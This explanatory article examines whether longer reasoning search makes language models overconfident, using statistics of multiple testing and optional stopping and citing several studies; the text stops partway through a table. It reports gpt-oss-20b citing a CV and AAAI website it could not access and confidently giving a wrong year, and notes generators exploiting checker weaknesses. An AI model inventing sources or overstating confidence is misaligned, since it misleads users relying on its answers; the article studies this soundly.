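# Does longer search by reasoning models produce more confident but unsupported answers?

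## How reasoning models search for an answer and decide to stop

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Most of these models have a setting that controls the chain's length. Longer chains have brought large gains in competition mathematics and programming. On some questions, though, a longer chain ends in a wrong answer that the model states with more confidence than it showed at the start.

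*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), a study of 14 models on factual questions, prints one such case in full. The researchers asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". At the low setting for reasoning effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted its uncertainty, and replied that it didn't know. At the high setting, it tried 2008, 2004 and 2005, among other years, and kept returning to 2005. It had no internet access, yet its chain of thought cited a CV and a list on the AAAI website. After several rounds of this, the model wrote, "I'm fairly sure it's 2005."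 The correct year is 1993, which neither chain mentions. The longer chain ruled it out near the start by wrongly assuming that the fellowship began in 2001.

### One long chain or many samples

A single chain of thought is already a search, although this is hard to see from the final answer. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) cut a chain at fixed points and asked the model for its answer at each one. In one example, the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model has to work out Allen's age ten years from now. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reasoned for 1,060 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It answered 99 when interrupted after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024. The correct answer is 109, and 99 is Allen's age today. Each of these numbers is a *candidate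 answer*, meaning any answer the model proposes during its search, whether or not it becomes the final answer.

A model can search by extending a single chain of reasoning, or by drawing many answers to the same question separately and keeping one. In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call the first method sequential and the second parallel. They note that parallel search succeeds only if at least one draw is right and the selection method then finds it. Many systems combine the two by growing several chains and dropping the weaker ones as they go. Google sells a parallel mode called Deep Think, which Doshi (2025) describes in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* as exploring several hypotheses at once.

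One of two common methods of choosing an answer is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The score can come from a reward model, as in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), or from the answering model itself, for instance from the probabilities it gave to its own words. Those probabilities can favor a wrong answer. In an experiment in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a model had 32 samples to choose from, some right and some wrong, and choosing by its own probabilities gave a right answer 76% of the time on one set of problems and 63% on another.

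*Self-consistency* takes a majority vote over the samples' final answers, without scoring them or considering the reasoning behind them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method and tested it with up to 40 samples per question. Accuracy on its arithmetic and commonsense problems consistently improved with more samples.

### What ends a search

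The simplest way to end a search is to set a fixed budget. For parallel search, the budget is the number of samples. For a chain, it is a limit on tokens. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes a technique in which the system appends the marker that closes the reasoning and the words "Final Answer:" when the chain reaches the limit, so the model has to give its current answer. Experimenters can also extend a search, as Zhao and colleagues did with some models by adding "Wait" each time the model was about to finish.

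Unlike a fixed budget, a confidence threshold takes into account how good the current answer looks. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the system computes a confidence score as the chain grows and stops once the score exceeds a chosen value. The paper adds a lower threshold at which the system gives up on a question that the model seems unable to solve. The counterpart in parallel search is to keep drawing answers until a check accepts one. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), if the check accepts a fraction p of the model's answers, the search takes 1/p draws on average, or about fifty draws if it accepts one answer in fifty. The formula is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so the search will also end on a question that the model cannot answer, provided the check occasionally accepts a wrong answer.

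A system can instead stop when successive answers along a chain agree, or when enough samples have given the same answer. The final answer can depend on how much agreement the system requires. On the problem about Allen's age, a rule that stopped at two equal answers in a row would have halted after 128 tokens with 99, while one that required three would have halted after 1,024 tokens with 109.

Finally, the model may decide for itself when to stop. Training on reasoning tasks can teach a model when to end its own chain, which Zhang and colleagues call internal scaling, and commercial systems now rely on it heavily. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* says that Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much, and that the effort setting is only soft guidance. The search for Mylopoulos's fellowship also ended this way. Nobody had set a numerical threshold,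 but the prompt asked the model to be sure, and the model continued its chain until it stated that it was sure.

All of these methods except the fixed budget use an *acceptance rule*, a condition for stopping the search and giving an answer. The condition is usually that a score exceeds a threshold. The rule often relies on *self-assessment*, which is any judgement of an answer by the model that produced it, such as stated confidence, token probabilities, agreement among samples or the model's check of its own work. An acceptance rule's *false-acceptance rate* is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and its *true-acceptance rate* is the probability that it accepts a right one.

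### The statistics of looking many times

Statisticians have long studied what happens when someone runs a test many times and reports only the success. A *null hypothesis* is the uninteresting explanation that a test is meant to rule out, such as that a coin is fair. Suppose we call a coin biased if it lands heads at least nine times in ten tosses. A fair coin does this with probability 11/1024, or about 1.1%, and calling it biased is then a *false positive*.

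*Multiple testing* means running many such tests. If the tests are independent and each has a chance α of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive among m tests is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For 100 fair coins and the test above, this probability is about 66%.

Now suppose that someone tosses all 100 coins, picks the one with the most heads, finds that it landed heads nine times, and reports that a fair coin would land heads at least that often only 1.1% of the time. That figure applies only to a coin chosen in advance. This coin should be compared with the best of 100 fair coins, which lands heads at least nine times in about two cases out of three. *Selective inference*, the branch of statistics that makes such comparisons, provides methods for testing a conclusion on the same data that led the analyst to choose it.

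*Optional stopping* can cause the same problem with a single coin. An experimenter tosses it, checks after every toss whether the result looks significant, and stops as soon as it does. Each check alone may have a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of checks. With no limit on the number of tosses, a fair coin is certain to look biased eventually, however strict the significance level set beforehand.

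*Calibration* is how well confidence matches accuracy, not whether answers have been tested. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 90% of the days they give a 90% chance of rain, and a model is well calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration does not require knowledge, since someone who guesses coin tosses at random and always claims 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

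For each candidate answer a reasoning model considers, the null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong. A wrong answer corresponds to a fair coin, and the acceptance rule corresponds to the test. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive, and the false-acceptance rate corresponds to α. Best-of-n sampling resembles picking the coin with the most heads, and a chain that runs until its confidence passes a threshold resembles the experimenter who checks after every toss.

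The analogy is loose in several places. Each coin toss provides new data about the coin, whereas a model that thinks without tools usually collects none. Everything in its chain comes from the question and its training. Qwen3-32B, for example, received no new facts between 99 and 109. Zhao and colleagues prove that, however long the search, its output cannot carry more information about the correct answer than the fixed model already contained. This weakens the comparison with optional stopping, where data keep arriving, but leaves the comparison with multiple testing mostly intact, since an analyst can run a thousand tests on one data set. Thinking can still be useful, because a model may contain the means of working out an answer without yet having worked it out.

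Candidates also depend on one another. Within a chain, the model writes each candidate with all the earlier ones in view, so the tenth appearance of "2005" is hardly a tenth independent test. Parallel samples do not see each other, but they come from the same model and share its systematic errors. The formula 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ assumes independent tests, so it no longer applies. With dependent tests, the probability of at least one false positive can lie anywhere from α, if the tests are copies of one another, up to m times α (or 1, if that is smaller). The number of tokens or samples is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how many separate chances of error a search contained.

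A third difference, important in practice, is that the statistician designs the test and knows α before the first toss, whereas the false-acceptance rate of a model's self-assessment has to be measured. That rate may vary from one kind of question to another.

### Wrong answers, error rates and confidence

Claims that longer search makes models "less reliable" can refer to any of three quantities. The *wrong-answer rate* is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, where the total includes questions on which it *abstains* (declines to answer). The *error among answers given* is the share of its answers that are wrong. Multiplying this by the share of questions answered gives the wrong-answer rate. The *gap between confidence and accuracy* is the difference between how sure the model was, on average, and how often it was right.

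The invented figures below show how these can differ. A model gets the same 100 questions three times, once with a short search and twice with a longer one. One of the longer searches makes the model more willing to answer, and the other makes it more cautious.

| | Short search | Longer search, more answers | Longer search, more abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24 | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 20 | 10 |
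| Abstentions | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Wrong-answer rate** | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| **Error among answers given** | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Average confidence in answers given | 65% | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy of answers given | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| **Confidence minus accuracy** | 5 points | 20 points | 0 points |

In the middle column, the model gives more wrong answers than before, although each answer is more likely to be right. It is also much too confident, since its answers are wrong five times as often as its stated confidence of 95% implies. In the last column, the wrong-answer rate has fallen and the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but half of its answers are wrong.

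Real models show the first of these patterns. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 think on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several steps of recall, the share of questions it answered wrongly rose from 10.4% to 15.4%. The model went from abstaining on three questions in four with almost no thinking to answering about 80% of them, while the error rate among the answers it gave fell from about 42% to 19%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

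The gap between confidence and accuracy is most closely related to the worry about unsupported answers. An *unsupported conclusion* is an answer that a model gives with more confidence than its evidence warrants, after accounting for the search that produced it. Such an answer can still be right, and a well-supported one can be wrong, so a single case like that of Mylopoulos cannot show how common unsupported conclusions are or what causes them.

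Researchers explain the effect of longer search in three ways. Some see it as uncorrected multiple testing, in which every further candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to pass an imperfect acceptance rule, so confident errors multiply unless the rule becomes stricter. Others argue that longer reasoning gathers evidence, because each step of working or checking draws out something the model knew but had not yet used, and that the added confidence is therefore mostly justified. Still others argue that models settle on an answer early and then produce reasons for it without really testing it.

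## The view that long search is uncorrected multiple testing

On this view, a model that searches until a candidate passes its acceptance rule is like an analyst who keeps running tests until one comes out significant. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, treat each candidate as a new hypothesis to test. They point out that a checker that is reliable on single candidates can still let wrong ones accumulate when a search uses it repeatedly. The argument is strongest for a search that stops at the first accepted candidate. Best-of-n sampling compares scores instead of stopping, so its chance of error is calculated differently.

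### When every candidate is wrong

Take a question that the model cannot answer, so that every candidate it proposes is wrong, and an acceptance rule with false-acceptance rate α. The rule rejects any one candidate with probability 1 − α. If the candidates are independent, it rejects n of them in a row with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. In all other cases the search ends with an answer, and the answer is wrong. The chance of at least one false acceptance in n tries is therefore

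1 − (1 − α)ⁿ,

which is the formula for the fair coins. With α at 5%, it comes to 5% for one try, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. When n times α is small, the chance is close to n times α, so a rule that accepts one wrong candidate in 10,000 does little harm in a search of twenty tries.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated such searches by replaying stored attempts at hard mathematics and programming problems, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. Each problem received no more attempts once the checker accepted one. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong attempts, most of the hopeless problems ended with an accepted wrong answer.

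Many checkers accept more than 5% of wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed the verdicts of eight language models that had judged answers to competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted about 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. With a 51% false acceptance rate, the formula gives an 88% chance of a false acceptance within three tries.

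That figure is too high, however, because the formula assumes that the rule is equally likely to accept a wrong answer on every question. If a rule instead accepted every wrong answer on one question in twenty and none on the others, its average false-acceptance rate would still be 5%, but twenty tries would be no more likely than one to end in a false acceptance. Real rules fall between these two cases. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges, so some wrong answers are much more persuasive than others. For separately drawn samples, the formula with an average α therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of a false acceptance.

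A search can exceed this limit if the generator adapts to the checker's verdicts, a case that Hegazy and colleagues allow for. Such a generator can find candidates that exploit the checker's weaknesses, which raises the false-acceptance rate during the search.

### One question compared with a mixture of questions

Now suppose that the model can sometimes answer the question. Each try produces a right candidate with probability p, and the rule accepts right candidates at a true-acceptance rate τ. On any given try, the rule accepts a right candidate with probability pτ and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)α. Otherwise the search goes on to another try, which has the same probabilities. Whenever the search stops, the odds of a wrong answer against a right one are therefore (1 − p)α to pτ, and

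error among answers given = (1 − p)α / (pτ + (1 − p)α).

This expression does not include the number of tries. A longer search makes the model more likely to give an answer, but an answer accepted on the twentieth try is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Iyengar proves the same result in another form, where the chance of a right answer is the chance that the rule accepts something multiplied by the precision, which is the share of accepted candidates that are right and does not depend on n.

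This is a problem for the multiple-testing view because it means that drawing more independent samples on a single question does not make an accepted candidate less trustworthy. The effect appears only across questions of different difficulty. Suppose each candidate has a 0.5 chance of being right on half of the questions, and the model never produces a right candidate on the other half. The rule accepts 5% of wrong candidates and 90% of right ones.

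On a single try, the model correctly answers 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 22.5% of all questions. It gives wrong answers to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.25% that are answerable and 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% that are unanswerable. So 3.75 / 26.25, or 14%, of the answers it gives are wrong. The table continues the calculation for longer searches.

| Tries allowed | Right answers (share of all questions) | Wrong answers (share of all questions) | Error among answers given | Error among answers accepted on the last try |
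|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 3.8% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 45.5% | 13.8% | 23% | 55% |
| 10 | 47.3% | 22.7% | 32% | 96% |
| 20 | 47.4% | 34.7% | 42% | over 99% |
| No limit | 47.4% | 52.6% | 53% | – |

After five tries, the search has ended for 96% of the answerable questions, and nearly all the questions still being searched are unanswerable. Going from five tries to twenty raises the share of right answers by 2 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 21.

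The same result follows from treating each rejection as evidence that the question is unanswerable. The rule rejects 52.5% of candidates on answerable questions and 95% on unanswerable ones, so every rejection multiplies the odds that the question is unanswerable by about 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 1 and reach about 200 to 1 after nine rejections. An acceptance on the tenth try is then almost certainly a mistake, even though the candidate passed the same test as one accepted on the first try.

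Allowing more tries can produce unsupported conclusions even if the model and the rule stay the same. Suppose a developer tests the rule on single tries, finds that 86% of accepted answers are right, and has the model state 86% confidence in whatever the rule accepts. The model is then well calibrated. If the developer later allows up to twenty tries and changes nothing else, only 58% of the answers given are right, so the model is overconfident by 28 percentage points.

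Real question sets are mixed in this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was right on an average of 27% of its attempts at the 128 competition problems that Iyengar examined. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Ignoring the mixture can make forecasts too optimistic. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use a checker's precision on single draws to predict how accurate a model becomes when it samples until the checker accepts. The prediction is exact for one question, and it correlated well with the measured gains in their experiments. In the example above, though, precision on single draws is 86%, while unlimited search gets only 47% of the questions right.

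### Many looks at the same evidence

The calculations so far treat every candidate as a separate draw. When a system instead monitors one chain of thought and stops once the model's confidence passes a threshold, each check covers all the text from the previous checks plus a little more.

Medical statisticians met a similar problem in clinical trials, where researchers want to look at the results while patients are still joining. In a 1974 note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Klim McPherson showed that if researchers test the accumulating data ten times at the 5% threshold, a treatment that does nothing has a nearly 20% chance of appearing to work at least once. That is less than the 40% for ten independent tests, because each look shares much of its data with the others. A stricter threshold at each look can bring the overall chance of a false positive back to 5%.

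For a chain of thought, this suggests that false acceptances should increase with the number of checks, but more slowly than with separate candidates. McPherson's 20% does not apply directly because a chain without tools, unlike a trial, receives no new data. The increase depends instead on how much the confidence score changes between checks. If the score never changes, repeated checks add no further chances of error, but if it fluctuates, a wrong answer's score has many chances to cross the threshold, and the search stops the first time it does.

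### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports an early experiment on a search that stops at the first accepted candidate. The researchers used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For each problem, a model wrote 200 programs, and the search took the first one that passed the tests. The researchers then ran that program through HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same problems, to check whether it was correct.

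One program that passed only the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also converted every number to an integer, so it would return 2.5 as 2. The original tests contained only integers, so they did not reveal the mistake.

Stroebl and colleagues gave a search one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a program that passed but was wrong. They did not deduct points for attempts. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

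The mixed example is similar. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the best limit is four tries. If the penalty is four times the reward, the best limit is one try, and above six times the reward it is better not to start.

The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, although it corresponds to the error among answers given, not α. They trace the rise to the same cause as in the mixed example. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, and after a few attempts mainly hard ones were left. In a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, they put the chance of a correct program at 87% on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and assume that the tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. A passing program is then wrong 4% of the time on an easy problem and 63% on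 a hard one.

The size of the effect varied by model. The error rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, for which many more attempts were worthwhile when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

These models are now old, and better models write fewer wrong programs. But Iyengar compared 17 models on the same problems and found that the original tests also catch a smaller share of the wrong programs that better models write. The false-acceptance rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. So α depends on the model as well as on the tests, and a rate measured with one model may be far too low for its successor.

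### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A more recent study, *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), grouped accepted answers by how many attempts they had needed. The study concerned training data, which developers often collect by sampling solutions until one has the right final answer. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem and compared the final answers with an answer key. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 300 of the solutions whose answers matched, without knowing which group each came from.

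| Attempts needed | Solutions that the mathematicians judged false |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. Two language models judged 1,000 solutions per group and marked a far smaller share as false, but for both models that share roughly doubled between the first group and the last.

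Rao and colleagues also prove that this pattern follows from simple assumptions. They assume that the checker accepts every right solution and a fixed share of wrong ones, and that all values of p, the model's chance of solving the problem, are equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, the later the first accepted solution arrives, the more likely it is to be wrong. As in the mixed example, this is because a late acceptance is a sign that the model can hardly solve the problem. If p is already known, the number of attempts doesn't affect the probability that the accepted solution is wrong.

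The study supports the multiple-testing view, but every solution had already matched the answer key, so most of the false positives presumably had the right final answer and faulty reasoning. The results therefore show that late successes are more often poorly reasoned, not that their final answers are more often wrong.

Such solutions are common in other settings too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the reasoning behind right final answers from six models. They counted a solution as false if it skipped essential steps, made unjustified assumptions, misunderstood a concept or contained calculation errors. One solution assumed three values of an unknown function without reason and still reached the right answer.

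False solutions were more common on harder problems. Drawing more samples raised both the share of problems with a right final answer and the share with a right answer and sound reasoning, but a gap remained between the two. The gap was largest for pass@N, a common measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right final answer. Some of the apparent benefit of drawing very many samples therefore comes from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

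This evidence is less direct than that of Rao and colleagues. In most of the experiments, a separate scoring model chose among the samples, so the search did not stop at the first one to pass. None of the models wrote the long chains of thought typical of reasoning models. The experiments do show that an answer key can be a poor check on the reasoning even though it is a perfect check on the final answer. A correct answer with invalid steps is still unsupported if the model gives those steps as its reason for being sure.

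### When a perfect checker is available

One objection is that this argument depends on an acceptance rule that sometimes accepts wrong answers. If α is zero, 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ is zero for any n, and the error among answers given is zero for any mixture of questions. Longer search can then only turn abstentions into right answers. In the mixed example, a model with a perfect checker would leave half of the questions unanswered however long it searched, but it would never give a wrong answer.

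The objection is correct, and for some tasks such checkers exist. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step is valid. Stroebl and colleagues use proof checkers as their example of a checker without false positives. Wang and colleagues add that formal proofs rule out right answers reached by wrong reasoning. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone mistranslates the original problem into the formal language, the checker may accept a valid proof of something else.

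Complete tests are also possible for some tasks. A program can check a finished Sudoku by looking at every row, column and box, even if the puzzle was very hard to solve. If a program has few possible inputs, a developer can test all of them. Ordinary unit tests are not complete, as the program that turned 2.5 into 2 shows.

A checker can make some mistakes, but they must be rare compared with the model's successes. If a model produces a right candidate once in a hundred tries, and the checker accepts 90% of right candidates and 1% of wrong ones, then 52% of the candidates it accepts are wrong. Bae found the same problem in the simulations, where the model solved between 1% and 9% of attempts on average. The benefit of directing attempts to the more promising problems fell by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong attempts, and nearly vanished at 5%. Bae concludes that unit tests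 and proof checkers usually make few enough mistakes, but that most learned scoring models make too many when the problems are hard.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that checking helps most in logic and mathematics and least where the answer depends on recall, as in the question about Mylopoulos's fellowship. A model needs essentially the same knowledge to check a remembered date as to produce it. Models were also biased toward accepting their own wrong answers, and training them to reason made this worse. So when a model uses its own confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, we need evidence before assuming a low false-acceptance rate.

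A second objection holds even if the checker is flawed. The calculations change only the number of tries, so the chance that each candidate is right stays the same. More tries can then raise the error rate among answers given or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Yet this rate fell by more than half when Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 think for longer on FRAMES. More tries alone cannot explain that drop, so either the later candidates were better than the earlier ones or the model had become better at telling which were right.

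## The view that longer reasoning gathers evidence

GPT-5's falling error rate makes sense if the model used its extra thinking to find reasons for and against its candidate answers. On this view, a penalty for longer searches would only make the model too cautious.

The mathematical case for this view is strong, but it depends on a demanding assumption. At every point in the search, the model's confidence in its current answer must equal the probability that the answer is right, given the full record so far, including rejected candidates and failed checks. If that holds, the model can stop at any point, and the answers it gives with at least 90% confidence will be right at least 90% of the time.

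### Why the stopping rule does not matter

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a model stops when its confidence reaches 90%, and sort the searches that stop by their complete records. By the premise, the answer is right in at least 90% of the searches that share any one record. The record also settles whether the search stops at that point, so learning that it did stop adds no information. The accuracy over all stopped searches is an average of these percentages, and an average of numbers that are all at least 90% is itself at least 90%. If P(r) is the probability that a search stops with record r, and c(r) is the model's confidence at that point, then

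P(right | the search stops) = Σ P(r) c(r) / Σ P(r) ≥ 0.9.

The number of candidates and the number of checks do not appear in the argument.

This is consistent with the mixed example, in which half of the questions were unanswerable and a model that reported 86% confidence was right only 58% of the time after up to twenty tries. That model's confidence did not satisfy the premise because it ignored earlier rejections. A model that took them into account would be 86% confident in a candidate accepted on the first try, 80% on the second, 45% on the fifth and 4% on the tenth. With a threshold of 75%, it would give up after two tries. The two views therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a model's confidence reflects the whole search.

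Statisticians have had the same argument about experiments. Rouder (2014) argues in *Optional stopping* that stopping when the results look good is no problem for Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it as data arrive. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments without an effect and 20,000 with one, and calculated the *posterior odds* for each, meaning how probable one hypothesis is relative to the other given the data. Among experiments of fixed size with odds of about 3.5 to 1 against an effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. Many more experiments now ended with odds near 10 to 1, but the odds still matched the true proportions.

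*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) explains that the stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant under both hypotheses, so the constant cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities.

The usual warnings about optional stopping still hold. When Rouder's simulated experiments stopped at the first result significant at the 5% level, 11.5% of those without a real effect reached significance, yet the posterior odds remained accurate. The 11.5% is how often an absent effect looks real. A user who has just received an answer mostly wants to know how likely it is to be right, which corresponds to the posterior odds, the odds that an effect is real given the data.

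### How often confidence can rise from 20% to 90%

The premise also leads to a prediction that experimenters can test. Take a candidate chosen before the search, with a 20% chance of being right, and let q be the probability that the model's confidence in it ever reaches 90%. The candidate is right in at least 90% of the cases where this happens, so 0.9 × q cannot be more than 20%, the candidate's overall chance of being right. Therefore

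q ≤ 0.2 / 0.9 = 22%.

At most a tenth of those cases can be wrong, so the chance that the candidate reaches 90% and is wrong is at most 2.2%, however long the search. Since 80% of such candidates are wrong, this amounts to a false-acceptance rate of no more than 2.8% for the entire search. (E-processes, which statisticians use for repeated looks at data, obey a similar limit.)

The limit holds however many candidates the model considers. The chance that a given candidate is wrong and still reaches 90% is at most one ninth of its starting probability. Since only one answer can be right, the starting probabilities add up to at most 100%, so the chance that any wrong candidate ever reaches 90% is at most 11%. In the multiple-testing calculation, by contrast, each additional wrong candidate had the same chance of acceptance as the ones before it.

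To run the test, an experimenter would collect, say, 1,000 candidates that a model initially gives a 20% chance, and track its confidence in each one. Apart from random variation, no more than 222 should ever reach 90%. The experimenter can count these without an answer key. If 500 reached 90%, the model's early confidence would have to be too low or its later confidence too high, and an answer key would show which. A model can pass without being calibrated, for instance if its confidence never changes.

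The experimenter has to ask about confidence in the same candidate answer each time. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the confidence a model states before thinking estimates whether it will solve the problem, while the confidence it states after answering estimates whether that answer is right. For example, a good mathematician may be 90% sure of solving an equation without yet favoring any solution.

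The 22% limit also does not apply to whichever answer is in the lead. Suppose a question has five possible answers, each with a 20% chance of being correct, and working through the problem always settles it. Confidence in the leading answer then rightly rises from 20% to 100% on every question, even though any particular answer reaches 100% only one time in five. Rising confidence alone therefore does not prove that the confidence is inflated.

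Rising confidence is especially weak evidence when researchers wait for the final answer and then trace the model's confidence in it backward, because the model chose that answer for ending up more probable than the alternatives. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. On visual mathematics problems, the probability of the model's eventual answer grew about equally whether that answer was right or wrong. The growth itself could be legitimate, but the similarity is more worrying because it means that a rise in this score does little to help a stopping rule distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

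If the premise holds, a model's confidence in a fixed claim should also show no change on average, whatever its starting value. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this on forecasts, disputed value questions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. In 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, the change depended on the starting value, with higher initial confidence tending to rise more. This is evidence against the premise, although another model inferred the confidence levels from the text, and the paper did not systematically study models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

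### When the questions come from a different mix

Rouder's guarantee depends on the *prior*, the probabilities that an analyst assigns before seeing any data. The simulated effects came from exactly the prior that the analysis assumed. In practice, many analysts use a default prior, a convenient standard choice that they do not fully believe.

de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulations with common default priors. They also looked at what happens when the data come from one fixed, plausible effect instead of from the prior. Under optional stopping, the posterior odds then no longer matched the true proportions, except for certain priors on background quantities such as the unknown spread of the data. Some default priors even depend on the planned number of observations. In that case Rouder's check is not well defined, because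 nobody knows which prior to use until the experiment has stopped.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) prove in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* that the odds stay calibrated under any stopping rule, provided the prior does not depend on that rule. But they stress that this guarantee holds only on average over the prior. They consider it a useful sanity check for exploratory research and too weak for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to put a new drug on the market, where most researchers would want a guarantee that holds for each possible state of the world separately.

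For a language model, the mix of questions serves as the prior. Suppose the model in the mixed example accounts perfectly for its earlier rejections and answers only when it is at least 75% confident. If half the questions are answerable, 83% of its answers are right. If only a tenth are answerable and nothing else changes, 43% are right, although its stated confidence in each answer is still between 80% and 86%. A developer who measured its calibration on the first set of questions would not detect this overconfidence.

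The guarantee can also fail because the true answer is not among the possibilities being considered. Rouder gives an example in which the analyst compares a small positive effect with an equally small negative one, and the real effect is zero. If sampling stops only when the odds favor the positive effect by 10 to 1, or after 80 observations, the analyst is twice as likely to get those odds as odds of 10 to 1 the other way. With unlimited data, the analyst is certain to reach 10 to 1 for the positive effect. Rouder replies that the odds contain no useful information in such a case, since neither hypothesis is close to the truth. That is a fair defense of Bayesian statistics, but a reasoning model can easily end up in the same position. Once gpt-oss-20b had excluded every year before 2001, it could only compare wrong dates for Mylopoulos's fellowship, such as 2005, and comparing them for longer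 could not produce the correct year.

### Whether reasoning models are well calibrated

The best evidence for this view comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The questions came from six sets of 1,000. Two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mainly test factual knowledge, and the other four contain harder multiple-choice problems, half of them mathematical. Every model had to reason about the question, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

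The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three, the chat model was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the multiple-choice format. A chat model usually reported 95% confidence but lowered it to 85% when the answer it had worked out was not among the options, an easy sign of a mistake.

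On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, were almost equally accurate, at 72% and 73%. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for the chat model and 4 for the reasoning model, so the reasoning model's better calibration was not just a side effect of getting more questions right. The chat model gave a confidence of either 85% or 95% on more than four in five questions, while the reasoning model used a wider range.

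To test whether the chain itself was responsible, the researchers cut chains on the two factual sets at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each cut. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily along the chain, while the chat models' calibration showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers "Cleisthenes" at every cut, but its confidence rises when the chain includes the fact that Cleisthenes created the Council of 500, falls when Pericles comes up as a candidate, and rises again when he is ruled out. Confidence should change this way if the model is weighing evidence.

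Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's chains, then asked the reasoning model again for its answer and confidence. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Chain the model saw | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| Without the reasoning about its confidence | 6.3 | 18.7 |
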